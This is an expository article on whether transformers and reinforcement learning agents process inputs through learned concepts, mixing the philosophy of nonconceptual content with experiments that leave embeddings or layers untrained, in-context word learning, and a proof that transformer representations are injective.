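# Concept-mediated processing in transformers and reinforcement learning agents, and what learned vectors carry

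## What does it mean to process an input through concepts?

An artificial neural network uses a large store of numbers to turn an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output. Researchers disagree about what happens in between. One view is that a network can process an input only through concepts it has learned, much as a person recognises a cup by knowing what cups are. A related dispute is whether the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a network computes along the way carry any meaning that training did not give them. Both disputes draw on machine learning, where experimenters can inspect and alter a network's parts, and on an older philosophical argument about whether perception depends on concepts.

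### Networks, parameters and training

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁ … xₙ by stored numbers w₁ … wₙ, adds the products and another stored number b, and applies a fixed function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The stored numbers are the network's parameters, or weights, and they normally start at random values. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes training as the gradual adjustment of these numbers to lower a measure of error, often over millions or billions of examples. An untrained network still has its random starting values, so it computes outputs, but they usually aren't useful.

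After training, a network's parameters stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations change because each is a vector that the network computes for a particular input.

The transformer, the dominant design for language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table of parameters supplies a vector for each token, called its embedding, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to a token's vector a weighted mix of information from other tokens. This lets the vector for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" carry information about the class. The network computes the attention weights afresh for every input, so despite their name they are activations, not parameters. Every layer reads from and adds to the vector at each position, which is called the residual stream. At the end, a readout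 turns the final vector into a score for every token that might come next.

A reinforcement learning agent learns from reward instead of from examples with known answers. It receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new observation. Training adjusts the parameters to increase the total reward over time. In many agents, an encoder turns the observation into a vector, and a later part of the network uses that vector to choose an action.

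### Three claims that sound alike

"The network processes everything through what it has learned" can mean at least three things. Processing is parameter-dependent if it uses stored parameters, whatever their origin. It is training-dependent if it exists only because training adjusted those parameters. It is concept-mediated if the input affects the output only through concepts. People often infer the strongest of these claims from the weakest, but a few simple devices show why that inference fails.

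A thermostat set to 20 degrees at the factory compares the room's temperature with that stored number and switches the heating on or off. Its processing is parameter-dependent, because changing the number changes its behaviour, even though nobody trained it.

An edge detector is a little closer to a real network. One simple version runs along a row of pixels and, for each neighbouring pair, adds −1 times the left pixel's brightness to 1 times the right pixel's. The row 10, 10, 200, 200 gives 0, 190, 0, where the large number marks the edge. An engineer can write these two parameters by hand. Early machine learning relied heavily on such handmade features, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes, whereas modern networks learn their own. A second detector could start with two random parameters and be trained on many varied rows with the right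 answers, adjusting the parameters to reduce the error until they settle at −1 and 1. The two detectors would then compute the same output for every image, but only the second would be training-dependent. Training-dependence is about where the parameters came from, so inspecting a single computation can't reveal it.

It would be odd to credit either detector with the concept of an edge. Each delivers a number at a location, and nothing in it can think of edges in general, or deny that something is an edge. Compare a person who looks at an object and judges "this is a cup". The same person can wish for a cup when there is none in sight, or wonder whether a vase might do as one. The judgement runs through a capacity that has plenty of other employment. Even here, though, only the judgement need run that way. When the cup slides off the table the same person may catch it before judging anything,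 so "concept-mediated" describes a route through a system and need not describe the whole of it. (Language models show a comparable split between what they can report and what they do automatically.)

Processing can also be concept-mediated without being training-dependent. A programmer can write a small system of symbols by hand, and psychologists still dispute whether people have some core concepts without learning them, according to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

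Every input passes through trained parameters, but this implies that every input passes through concepts only if whatever training produces counts as a concept. Whether it does depends on how much something must do to count as a concept.

### How much a concept has to do

In the loosest sense, a concept is any learned feature, meaning a property of inputs that part of a network has become sensitive to because this lowered the network's error. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from such features, which they take to be directions in a network's activation space, and argue that they work like human concepts in relevant respects. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions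 of it in several languages. It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present in the input, which suggests that it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the experimenters amplified it, the model steered every conversation to the bridge, naming it, for example, as the most calorific food at McDonald's. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the parameters hold such a feature as a disposition to respond, and activations show it operating.

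The bridge feature does much more than the loose reading requires. Beckmann and Queloz accept that many learned features will match no human concept, and the trained edge detector would also count as a concept on the loose reading. If that is all a concept is, claiming that trained networks process inputs through concepts adds little to the claim that they process them through what they have learned.

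In the middle grade, a concept is a representation of a kind or property that a system can reuse across contexts and combine with others for many tasks. This is close to the usage in cognitive psychology. In *What's in a Concept?*, the philosopher Thompson (2023) summarises that field as usually treating a concept as an organised body of knowledge about a category, stored in memory and available for perception, thought and action. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) attributes concepts to language models in this sense. It found that the representations of different concepts converged on a stable pattern of relations, independent of context, and that this pattern predicted how well the models did on other tasks.

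Sorting things into kinds is not enough to count as processing them through concepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/ without having any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the strictest standard, the generality constraint, in 1982. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. Thinking "the cup is blue" thus uses two separable abilities, one for thinking of the cup and one for thinking of things as blue, and the thinker must be able to use each in other thoughts. With ten ideas of individuals and ten of properties, a thinker can form a hundred simple thoughts from twenty abilities. A system that had to learn each response separately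 might have ninety-nine of them and lack the last. Defenders of the constraint usually limit it to combinations that make sense. Not everyone accepts the constraint; Jerry Fodor, for example, held that having one concept does not depend on which others a thinker has.

Some theorists ask for more than Evans's constraint. *Concepts as plug play devices* (Shea, 2022) stresses that people use concepts to work out what to do or what is the case when no current stimulus prompts them. In Shea's later account, reviewed in *Distinctively Human*, a concept is a label in working memory that a thinker can move around independently of the information it gives access to. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea grants that language models lack many of the special-purpose systems people use to simulate situations, and that they seem to have no cognitive map of space. A network could therefore meet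 Evans's constraint and still fall short of a human thinker in these ways.

### Perceiving without concepts

Philosophers have argued for forty years over whether perception needs concepts in anything like the demanding senses. Evans opened the modern debate in the same 1982 work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) gives the central idea, which is that a mental state can represent the world even though its bearer "need not possess the concepts required to specify" its content. Beliefs seem to require those concepts. If someone believes that the car is in the driveway, it is wrong to describe that belief in terms of elementary particles, even if particles are what make it true, because the believer does not think of the car in those terms. Evans held that information from the senses starts out nonconceptual and becomes conscious only when it feeds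 a system that thinks and applies concepts. Most later writers have asked whether conscious experience itself is nonconceptual.

Much of the debate has been about fineness of grain. A person can see that two colour chips, red₂₇ and red₂₉, differ slightly while having only the concept red for both. The experience seems to represent more than the person's concepts can express, so its content cannot consist of those concepts.

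John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that a perceiver with no name for red₂₇ can still think "that shade" while looking at the chip, and that this demonstrative concept is exactly as fine-grained as the experience. The reply mattered to McDowell because he held that only conceptual states can stand in rational relations to beliefs, so an experience without conceptual content could cause a belief about the chip but could not justify it.

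The most damaging objection concerns memory. McDowell describes the demonstrative concept as a capacity to recognise the shade, and such a capacity has to outlast the first encounter. Yet people can tell apart far more shades than they can recognise again, even moments later. If a concept must allow re-identification, "that shade" often does not count as one. Defenders of McDowell have replied by loosening or dropping this requirement.

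Coliva and Bermúdez have both pointed out a further gap in McDowell's strategy. Showing that perceivers have a concept for every shade they see would remove an objection to conceptualism, but the conceptualist must also show that nobody could see the shade without the concept. Richard Heck adds that one seems to have to see the colour before one can point to it in thought. Bill Brewer denies that there are two steps, holding that to have the experience is to entertain the demonstrative thought.

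The other leading argument, which Christopher Peacocke came to regard as the most important, starts from animals and infants. A dog or a baby seems to see a brown tree against green grass much as an adult does, yet it is hard to believe that either has all the concepts needed to describe the scene accurately. In Renée Baillargeon's drawbridge study, infants grew used to a screen rotating through a half-turn, then paid renewed attention when it appeared to pass through an object placed behind it. They evidently represented the hidden object. Many psychologists think, however, that such representations belong to a specialised system for tracking objects and can't be used for thinking about anything else. If so, the representations violate the generality constraint and are not conceptual.

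But the conclusion depends on the constraint. Someone who thinks that having the concept of an F requires only telling Fs from other things and acting suitably will take the same experiment as evidence that infants have concepts. The infant's behaviour cannot settle which view of concepts is right.

A third group of cases is closer to machines. David Marr's theory of vision includes states that register zero-crossings, which are places where a measure of changing brightness switches sign and which therefore mark edges. Ordinary perceivers have no concept of a zero-crossing, and these states operate regardless of what the perceiver believes. The same is true of the rules of grammar that linguists attribute to speakers who could not state them. McDowell regards such states as having only "as if" content, a view that conflicts with the practice of cognitive science, according to the Stanford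 Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies.

A nonconceptual representation is a state that represents something although the system lacks, or does not use, the concepts needed to describe it. Michael Tye observes that the concept of a vase may help a person see an ambiguous drawing as a vase rather than two faces, but that someone without the concept could have the same experience. A concept can therefore help produce a state whose content is nonconceptual, so processing an input through concepts does not guarantee that the resulting content is conceptual.

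### Seeing blue and knowing "this is blue"

Indian Buddhist philosophers had made a similar distinction some two thousand years earlier. The Abhidharma schools sought to analyse all experience into momentary elements. One of their treatises, the *Collection on Consciousness*, contains a formula that later authors repeated for centuries: visual awareness grasps blue, but not "this is blue". The mental awareness that follows can grasp both, once it grasps the name. Seeing blue is therefore nonconceptual on this account, while judging that something is blue is conceptual.

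The Abhidharma philosophers knew that this formula had a difficulty. To grasp blue, visual awareness must already separate blue from yellow and red, which looks like a rudimentary sort of classification. They accepted that the senses make minimal discriminations but still described them as free of conceptual construction. Vasubandhu, who wrote around the fourth or fifth century, defended this usage by noting that people call a horse with only one foot footless.

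Thompson uses modern psychology to clarify the distinction. Sensory discrimination means detecting a difference, as when someone sees that two blues side by side are not quite the same. Recognition means identifying one of them again when it appears alone, and a person can discriminate between two shades without being able to recognize either. The old formula is coherent if mere seeing is discrimination and "this is blue" is recognition. Whether recognition is enough for having a concept remains open. It is enough on a minimal account, but a stringent account also requires that the knowledge persist in long-term memory, be usable in reasoning and planning, and combine with other concepts into complex ones. Thompson takes a position between the two and calls recognition "proto-conceptual".

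The later philosopher Dharmakīrti took the minimal side, and his account of how concepts arise suits learning machines rather well. Several medicinal plants lower fever, each in its own way, with no shared inner property that explains the effect. People group them because they care about the effect and overlook the differences. On this theory, a concept is a way of excluding whatever lacks the effect. Beckmann and Queloz describe learned features similarly, since a network learns to distinguish between inputs only if doing so improves its predictions.

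Thompson warns that without an exact account of concepts, the notion of the nonconceptual is "equally ill defined". Chaturvedi (2018), in *Concepts, Attention, and the Contents of Conscious Visual Experience*, shows how the choice of definition can settle the debate trivially. If telling Fs from non-Fs is enough to have the concept F, there is no nonconceptual content; if having a concept requires language and explicit reasoning, almost all perception is nonconceptual. Chaturvedi defends a conceptualism without language, but wants a standard that doesn't decide the matter by definition. Existing arguments have not established one. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *The Scope of the Conceptual*, examined ten of them and concluded that philosophers had been drawing the line in many different ways and that all ten arguments face considerable difficulties. The question of whether neural networks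 process everything through concepts is likewise too ambiguous for a simple yes or no. It is more useful to ask which of the abilities that go with concepts a given network has.

### Tests for having a concept

Four abilities can serve as tests for concepts: applying a representation regardless of context, reusing it in several tasks, recombining it with others, and relying on it to produce behaviour. These abilities tend to occur together in people, but they may not in machines. According to a January 2026 talk, *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, scientists have devised ways of testing animals, infants and patients with brain damage, but current AI models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural system. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass the others.

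Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, designed experiments to test several of these abilities. They made simple images in 18 classes. Each class had an invented name, such as "dax", and was a combination of a layout, a shape and a type of outline. Simple classifiers learned to name the images from vectors produced by five image networks, with about 98% accuracy.

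To test for context-independence, they trained another classifier, called a probe, to predict one property from the vectors, such as whether the layout was horizontal, vertical or a ring. They trained it on images that all had the same shape and outline, then tested it on images with new shapes and outlines. Accuracy was around 75%, compared with a third or a half for guessing, depending on the property, and it rose when the training images were more varied. The network apparently represented "vertical" in much the same way for ovals as for rectangles.

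A representation passes the test of reuse if it serves more than one task. The infant's object-tracking system would fail if it really is sealed off from the rest of thought. A common structure among a language model's concepts has been found to predict its performance on several tasks, which suggests that the model would pass, although this correlation doesn't show whether the model uses the structure each time.

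Recombination tests are the experimental counterpart of Evans's constraint. For example, researchers train a network on sentences in which a certain word occurs only as a subject, then test it on sentences in which the word is an object. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers do this almost perfectly in artificial languages. The same transformers failed almost completely when they had to build sentence structures deeper than any in training, though later work traced part of the failure to quirks of the test and got much better results after removing them. The first, easier test is closer to Evans's constraint, which requires new combinations of familiar elements rather than new grammatical forms. However, correct outputs don't establish that a network has separable abilities inside. Lovering and Pavlick tested for separable abilities by deleting one property from a vector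 and checking whether the others survived, and their networks largely passed.

Causal use is the hardest of the four to establish, because a probe may find information that the network never uses. Millière and Buckner therefore call a state a representation only if it carries information about some feature and the system uses that information. For example, a language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". If erasing information about singular and plural from its activations disrupts verb agreement, the model was using that information. Experiments have found this disruption. Full representation also requires that the state can be wrong, which brings in theories of what determines reference.

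All five of Lovering and Pavlick's networks failed this test. After the experimenters deleted the layout from a vector, the probe could no longer find it, but the classifier still distinguished names that differed only in layout. The deletion method may explain the failure, since it removed only linearly encoded information, and only along the most prominent direction. Alternatively, the vector may have contained "dax" as a separate unit alongside the parts that make up a dax. Later successful interventions, including the one on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, show that at least some learned features affect a model's output.

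The failure bears on mediation as well as possession. A network may have a concept that passes every test, while the input still affects the output through other paths. To show that the network's processing is concept-mediated, an experimenter would have to hold the concept's representation fixed, vary the input, and find that the output stays the same. In Lovering and Pavlick's experiment, the layout of the image still affected the answer after the concept of layout was no longer detectable.

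## Does every input to a transformer pass through trained parameters?

Dependence on parameters is the easiest of the three claims to check. A transformer's forward pass, the computation from input to output, is a fixed sequence of operations, so one can check whether each operation uses parameters and where they came from. In an ordinary language model, every input passes through trained parameters, with an odd exception for tokens that never appeared in the training text. Researchers have tested whether this is necessary by leaving different parts of the model untrained.

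### From text to word scores

Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each with its number in a list, the vocabulary, so that "the" might become 278. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a greedy algorithm builds this list from a smaller body of text than the one the model trains on. A common version starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. The tokeniser is therefore fitted to data, but separately, before the network trains, and it stays the same during that training.

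The network first looks up each token in the embedding table E, a matrix with one row per token. Token number t gets the vector x = E[t]. The lookup is a fixed operation that returns learned numbers.

Attention also needs information about word order. Some models add a learned vector for each position in the text. Many recent ones instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares. The rotation angles grow with position, so the comparison depends on how far apart two tokens are. The designer sets these angles, and training doesn't change them.

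Each layer has two steps, attention and a feed-forward step, for which Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, give the standard formulas. Before each step the network normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard scale. The original method, LayerNorm, computes

γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The subtraction and division are fixed, whereas γ and β are learned. Newer models often skip the subtraction and β.

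In the attention step, three learned matrices Q, K and V turn each normalised vector into a query q = xQ, a key k = xK and a value v = xV. For a given position, the network scores its query against the key at every position j up to and including its own. It then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

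Here d is the number of entries in a key. The step's output is the weighted sum of the values multiplied by another learned matrix, O, which gives (Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ)O. Real models run many of these steps, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

The feed-forward step processes the vector x at each position separately. It computes φ(xA)B, where A and B are learned matrices and φ is a fixed nonlinear function that lets the network compute more than weighted sums. Llama-family models add a third learned matrix, G, as a kind of gate, and compute (φ(xG) ⊙ xA)B.

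The network adds the output of each step to the residual stream. After the last layer, it normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the readout matrix U. A final softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Many models save parameters by reusing the embedding table as the readout, so that U = Eᵀ.

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Tokenisation | Fitted to data beforehand |
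| Embedding lookup | Rule fixed by design, table learned |
| Position | Learned vectors, or rotations fixed by design |
| Normalisation | Arithmetic fixed by design, γ and β learned |
| Queries, keys and values | Learned matrices |
| Scores and softmax | Fixed by design |
| Mixing the values | Sum fixed by design, output matrix learned |
| Feed-forward step | Matrices learned, curve fixed by design |
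| Residual addition | Fixed by design |
| Readout | Learned matrix, softmax fixed by design |

Every input to a transformer passes through at least the embedding table and the readout, both of which are trained. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, part of the original embedding can reach the readout without going through any attention or feed-forward matrix.

However, some rows of the embedding table get little training. The tokeniser and the network learn from different texts, so some tokens in the vocabulary hardly ever occur in the network's training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) traces "glitch tokens", which make a model's output erratic, to this mismatch. Such a token still passes through parameters, but those parameters reflect almost nothing about how people use it.

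Training can even change a row without a single example of its token. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, studied what happens to the readout vectors of two tokens that never appear. They proved that each step of gradient descent, the usual training method, multiplies the distance between the two vectors by at most

1 − λη + ηr²p

where η is the size of the step, λ is the strength of a standard penalty on large parameters, r is an upper limit on the length of the network's final vector, and p is the highest probability the network gives to either token on a training example. Once the network fits its data well, p is close to zero and the factor falls below 1. The penalty keeps shrinking the difference between the two vectors, and no example pushes them apart. Where the embedding table doubles as the readout, the input vectors collapse as well.

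Google's Gemma 3 models, whose vocabulary includes 99 tokens reserved for later use, show the effect. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the smallest model, it averaged 0.78 between the reserved tokens' vectors, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, the averages were 0.24 and 0.01. The reserved tokens' vectors are training-dependent because training moved them, but their contents are a by-product of the training method, not knowledge of any word.

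### An attention step by hand

A small example shows how much the parameters can matter. Take three tokens with the vectors x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and x₃ = (0, 1), and suppose that the first is the last in the text, so that its query can draw on all three. Without any matrices, the natural measure of relevance is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It gives:

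- x₁ · x₁ = 1
- x₁ · x₂ = 0.8
- x₁ · x₃ = 0

On this measure the token is most relevant to itself and x₃ is irrelevant to it.

A real attention head multiplies the vectors by Q and K first. Its score for tokens i and j, leaving out the division by √d, is xᵢQKᵀxⱼᵀ, so only the product M = QKᵀ matters. Let M be [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which swaps the two entries of a vector. Then x₁M = (0, 1), and the scores become:

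- (0, 1) · x₁ = 0
- (0, 1) · x₂ = 0.6
- (0, 1) · x₃ = 1

The second set of scores reverses the order of the first. The softmax turns the first set into weights of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17, and the second into 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49. If the values are the vectors themselves, the head adds about (0.76, 0.39) to the residual stream in the first case and (0.44, 0.69) in the second. Such a reversal is often useful for processing language, because a verb's subject is more relevant to it than other verbs that resemble it.

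The input vectors were the same both times, so the parameters alone determined what counted as relevant. The same is true of the plain dot product, which a head computes when M is [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. The example shows that attention depends on parameters, but not that they must be trained, since a handwritten or random M would also rank the tokens.

### Arbitrary codes and measurements

How much a network must learn before it can use an input depends on what the input is like. Token numbers are arbitrary codes. If "cat" is 9,246 and "dog" is 3,290, the difference between the numbers is unrelated to the difference between the animals. Swapping the numbers of "cat" and "carburettor", along with the matching rows of E and columns of U, would not change how the network treats any text.

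Pixel values, unlike token numbers, are measurements. A brightness of 101 means slightly more light than a brightness of 100, and neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. Each number in a digital sound recording stands for the air pressure at one moment. In both cases, similar numbers mean similar things even before training. This allowed an engineer to write an edge detector with two parameters that subtracts neighbouring pixel values. Subtracting neighbouring token numbers would reveal nothing of interest. The similarity between nearby values also helps explain why untrained image networks can extract useful features, an earlier finding that *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) cites.

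Text in this form keeps its repetition and order, because the same number always marks the same token. A network can use both without any information about what the tokens mean. But the numbers don't indicate which tokens resemble one another. In an ordinary model the learned embedding table supplies this information, though that doesn't mean a transformer needs one to handle language.

### Leaving the embeddings untrained

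Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, tested that conclusion by building the table from the shapes of letters. A program drew each token as a small black-and-white picture and converted it into a vector by a fixed procedure. Bochkov then froze the table, so training could not change it, and trained all the other layers in the usual way. The models had up to 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens, mostly English with Russian or Chinese. The frozen vectors grouped tokens by length, not meaning. Even so, the training error followed almost the same curve as in an identical model with a trainable table.

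Letter shapes still carry some information, since related words often share a spelling. So Bochkov also replaced the pictures with random black-and-white noise. That model learned too, but took five to ten times as long.

Bochkov went further and argued that frozen embeddings improve reasoning, because a trainable table has to represent both a token's form and its meaning. As evidence, a model with frozen embeddings scored 22.29% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, while one with trainable embeddings scored 11.37%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so neither model showed any sign of reasoning, and the gap between them is hard to interpret.

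A larger experiment, in Bochkov's *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), gave clearer results. Bochkov replaced the pictures with token numbers written in binary. Each of the 49,152 tokens had a code of 16 zeros and ones, repeated 128 times to fill a vector of 2,048 entries. Bochkov trained five models, each with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters, on 100 billion predictions each. One had a learned table, and the other four had fixed codes. Two of those four used the plain binary digits, one of them with an extra layer, and the other two used altered versions of the digits. All five had a trainable readout.

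The model with the learned table still did modestly better than the models with fixed codes. It predicted the last word of a passage correctly 47.7% of the time, against 42.3% to 44.5% for the fixed codes. It chose the sensible continuation of a short description in 57.8% of cases, against 51.4% to 53.3%, and correctly answered 72.7% of questions about everyday physical situations, against 70.5% to 71.5%. The extra layer restored most of the parameters that the fixed codes had saved, but it did not close the gap.

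Bochkov also tested whether token numbers are arbitrary by training one of the four models with a scrambled version of the binary codes. Each token still had its own code, but it shared digits with different tokens than before. This model scored 42.3% on last words, against 42.8% for the plain codes, and did slightly better on the physical questions. Bochkov trained each large model only once, so differences this small may be chance. A learned table evidently helps, but a transformer can achieve most of the same performance with codes that only tell tokens apart.

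In one setting, an untrained embedding table worked better than a trained one. Lazić and colleagues trained small transformers on logic puzzles with rules such as "If A then B", then tested them with symbols that had never occurred in training. Models with the standard design and a trainable table failed, partly because the vectors of the unseen symbols had collapsed together. When the table was frozen at its random starting values, the vectors stayed well apart and the models could handle the new symbols. The same table served as the readout, so both ends of the network were untrained. They do not recommend this for general use, because ordinary language models usually benefit from trainable embeddings.

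### Training only the embeddings

Two years earlier, Zhong and Andreas had done the reverse. They left all the layers of a transformer at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings, including those for position, and the readout. With two layers and vectors of 1,024 entries, the network reached 100% accuracy on four tasks:

- adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199
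- adding ten-digit numbers
- finding the value that went with a given marker earlier in a sequence
- deciding whether a string of brackets was balanced

Zhong and Andreas concluded that the random layers already contained ways of doing these tasks, and that training only had to find an encoding of the inputs that used them. Further tests complicate this account. When they trained the embeddings but not the readout, the network still solved three of the tasks perfectly, but on remainders it got 68% of the training examples right and only about 1% of new ones. In the version that succeeded on remainders, the learned embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, as they do in fully trained networks. A circle represents remainders well, so the embeddings themselves contained some of the solution.

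The method did much worse on tasks that required storing many facts. Given 262,144 random associations to memorise, a fully trained transformer got 80.5% right and one with random layers got 4.5%. On simple children's stories, the fully trained network reached a prediction error of 1.35, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. The network with random layers reached 2.64, equivalent to about fourteen tokens. Its stories were mostly grammatical and on topic but made little sense.

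Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, divided the layers more finely. They froze the feed-forward matrices in one model and the query and key matrices in another. In a third, they replaced the attention weights with a fixed random pattern that did not depend on the input. They trained everything else. The table gives accuracy at looking up a value in a list, following a chain of such lookups and memorising random associations, together with the prediction error on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

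| Left untrained | Lookup | Chained lookup | Memorising | Error on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 2.78 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 100% | 99.89% | 19% | – |
| Query and key matrices | 97.01% | 96.73% | 69% | 3.07 |
| Whole attention pattern | 11.24% | 48.58% | 67% | 3.73 |

The model with random query and key matrices performed surprisingly close to the standard one. Its attention weights could still improve because they depend on the vectors as well as the matrices. In the example worked by hand, moving the vectors while keeping M fixed could also change the ranking of the tokens. The model with a fixed attention pattern could not adjust its weights this way, and it could no longer look things up. Freezing the feed-forward matrices did the most damage to memorising, but that model had only half as many trainable parameters as the standard one, so the comparison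 is not quite fair.

Together, these experiments left every main part of the transformer untrained at least once, and the network could still do something useful each time. So no single component has to be trained, and an input does not have to pass through trained parameters at every step where an ordinary model has them.

Something still has to be fitted to the task. A network's starting values cannot contain a random list of associations, the vocabulary of Korean or the plot of a story except by luck. Training is the usual way to add such information, though in a simple case an engineer could set the parameters by hand. Zhong and Andreas also mention research in which a search through an untrained network found a smaller network inside it that performed well without any change to its parameters. However, the search used data to decide which connections to keep, so it fitted the selection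 of connections, rather than their values, to the task.

### A new word in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a word after training has ended. If the prompt says that a dax is a small boat and asks where to keep one, most current models will suggest a harbour. The parameters do not change. The tokeniser splits "dax" into pieces that already have embeddings, and attention brings information from the definition to later occurrences of the word. The new meaning exists only in the activations, so a later conversation would have to include the definition again.

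Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, isolated this ability by using one placeholder token for every new word. The placeholder had the same embedding whether it stood for "ski" or "Hittites", so the model could only tell the two apart from the surrounding sentences. They trained small transformers from scratch on sets of such sentences, using about as much text as a child hears in a year. In the test, the models saw four examples of each of four new words, then chose which word belonged in another sentence. The models trained on speech to children chose correctly 72% of the time and those trained on more varied text 77%, compared with 25% for guessing. Llama-3 8B, a much larger model trained on far more text, scored 71% and 78% on the same two sets of words.

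Matching topics may account for part of these scores, since a sentence about snow probably belongs with other sentences about snow. Another test removed that shortcut by using sentences on unrelated subjects. The model saw two new words, for example one used as a noun and the other as a verb, and had to place each in the right sentence. Llama-3 8B scored 64%, compared with 50% for guessing, and 83% after the researchers trained only the embeddings of the placeholder and a separator token. In a related task from *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), the more recent models GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash all used context sentences to sort 20 invented verbs of giving and 20 of motion without a mistake.

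*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removed even the familiar words around the new one. It trained a transformer on sequences of equations such as "dc = c", written with 16 symbols that stood for the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, as in adding hours on a clock. The symbols changed their meanings at random from one sequence to the next, so no embedding could store what a symbol stood for, and the network had to work it out from the other equations. For instance, "dc = c" implies that d leaves every element of its group unchanged, so "dp" is p. The trained network reached near-perfect accuracy on equations whose answers it could not copy from earlier in the sequence, and it also handled groups that had not been in its training.

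Accuracy on these equations stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly, although the architecture and the kind of prompt stayed the same. The network can therefore learn a new symbol from the prompt without further training, but it relies on parameters set by earlier training to use the content that the definition supplies.

Real new words are harder for models than invented ones in tidy sentences. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected Korean words that had appeared after the models' training data ended. On average, 13 commercial models correctly defined 11.1% of them from the word alone and 31.2% after seeing it in one sentence. With the sentence, GPT-3.5 Turbo defined 5.3% correctly and GPT-5 defined 49.4%, but their lists of words differed because their training ended at different times. The models were much better at choosing the right word for a gap from four options,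 averaging 83.3%.

Earlier training can also make a model less ready to adopt a new name for an object. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) gave models that handle both images and text a made-up name for an object in a picture. The models adopted the name most readily for objects unlike anything familiar and least readily for objects that already had an ordinary name.

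## What does a network hold before it is trained?

An untrained transformer's parameters are random numbers, so they contain no information about language. The transformer still computes a vector for every prompt, and the same prompt always gets the same vector as long as the parameters don't change. Even before training, these vectors might preserve the whole prompt, fail to distinguish different prompts, or group words in ways that resemble concepts.

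### A separate vector for every prompt

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ordinary conditions, two different prompts have probability zero of producing the same final vector in a transformer. The result is surprising because normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) both become (−1, 0, 1), and attention blends vectors from several positions into one.

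Their theorem concerns r(s; θ), the vector at the last position after the last layer, for a prompt s and parameters θ. Suppose that the parameters start at random values from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution, and that training then takes any finite number of gradient steps with sizes between 0 and 1. With probability 1,

r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) whenever s ≠ s′

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. A function like this, which never gives two inputs the same output, is injective. The theorem also covers a network that has taken no steps at all.

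The proof starts with two different prompts and the function h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², the squared distance between their vectors. The prompts have the same vector exactly where h is zero. A transformer uses only additions, multiplications, exponentials, division by positive numbers and similarly smooth operations, so h is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. For instance, x² − y is zero along a curve in the plane. The curve has no area, so a random point in a square has probability 0 of landing on it.

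We therefore need only one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. If they end in different tokens, we can set all the layers' parameters to zero, which leaves only the embeddings, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ only in length, different position vectors separate them. If they have the same length and the same last token, one attention head can copy information from the first place where they differ to the last position. Such a setting always exists, so h is not zero everywhere, and the parameters that make these two prompts collide have no volume. Because the vocabulary and the prompt length are finite, there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, and the union of their collision sets also has no volume.

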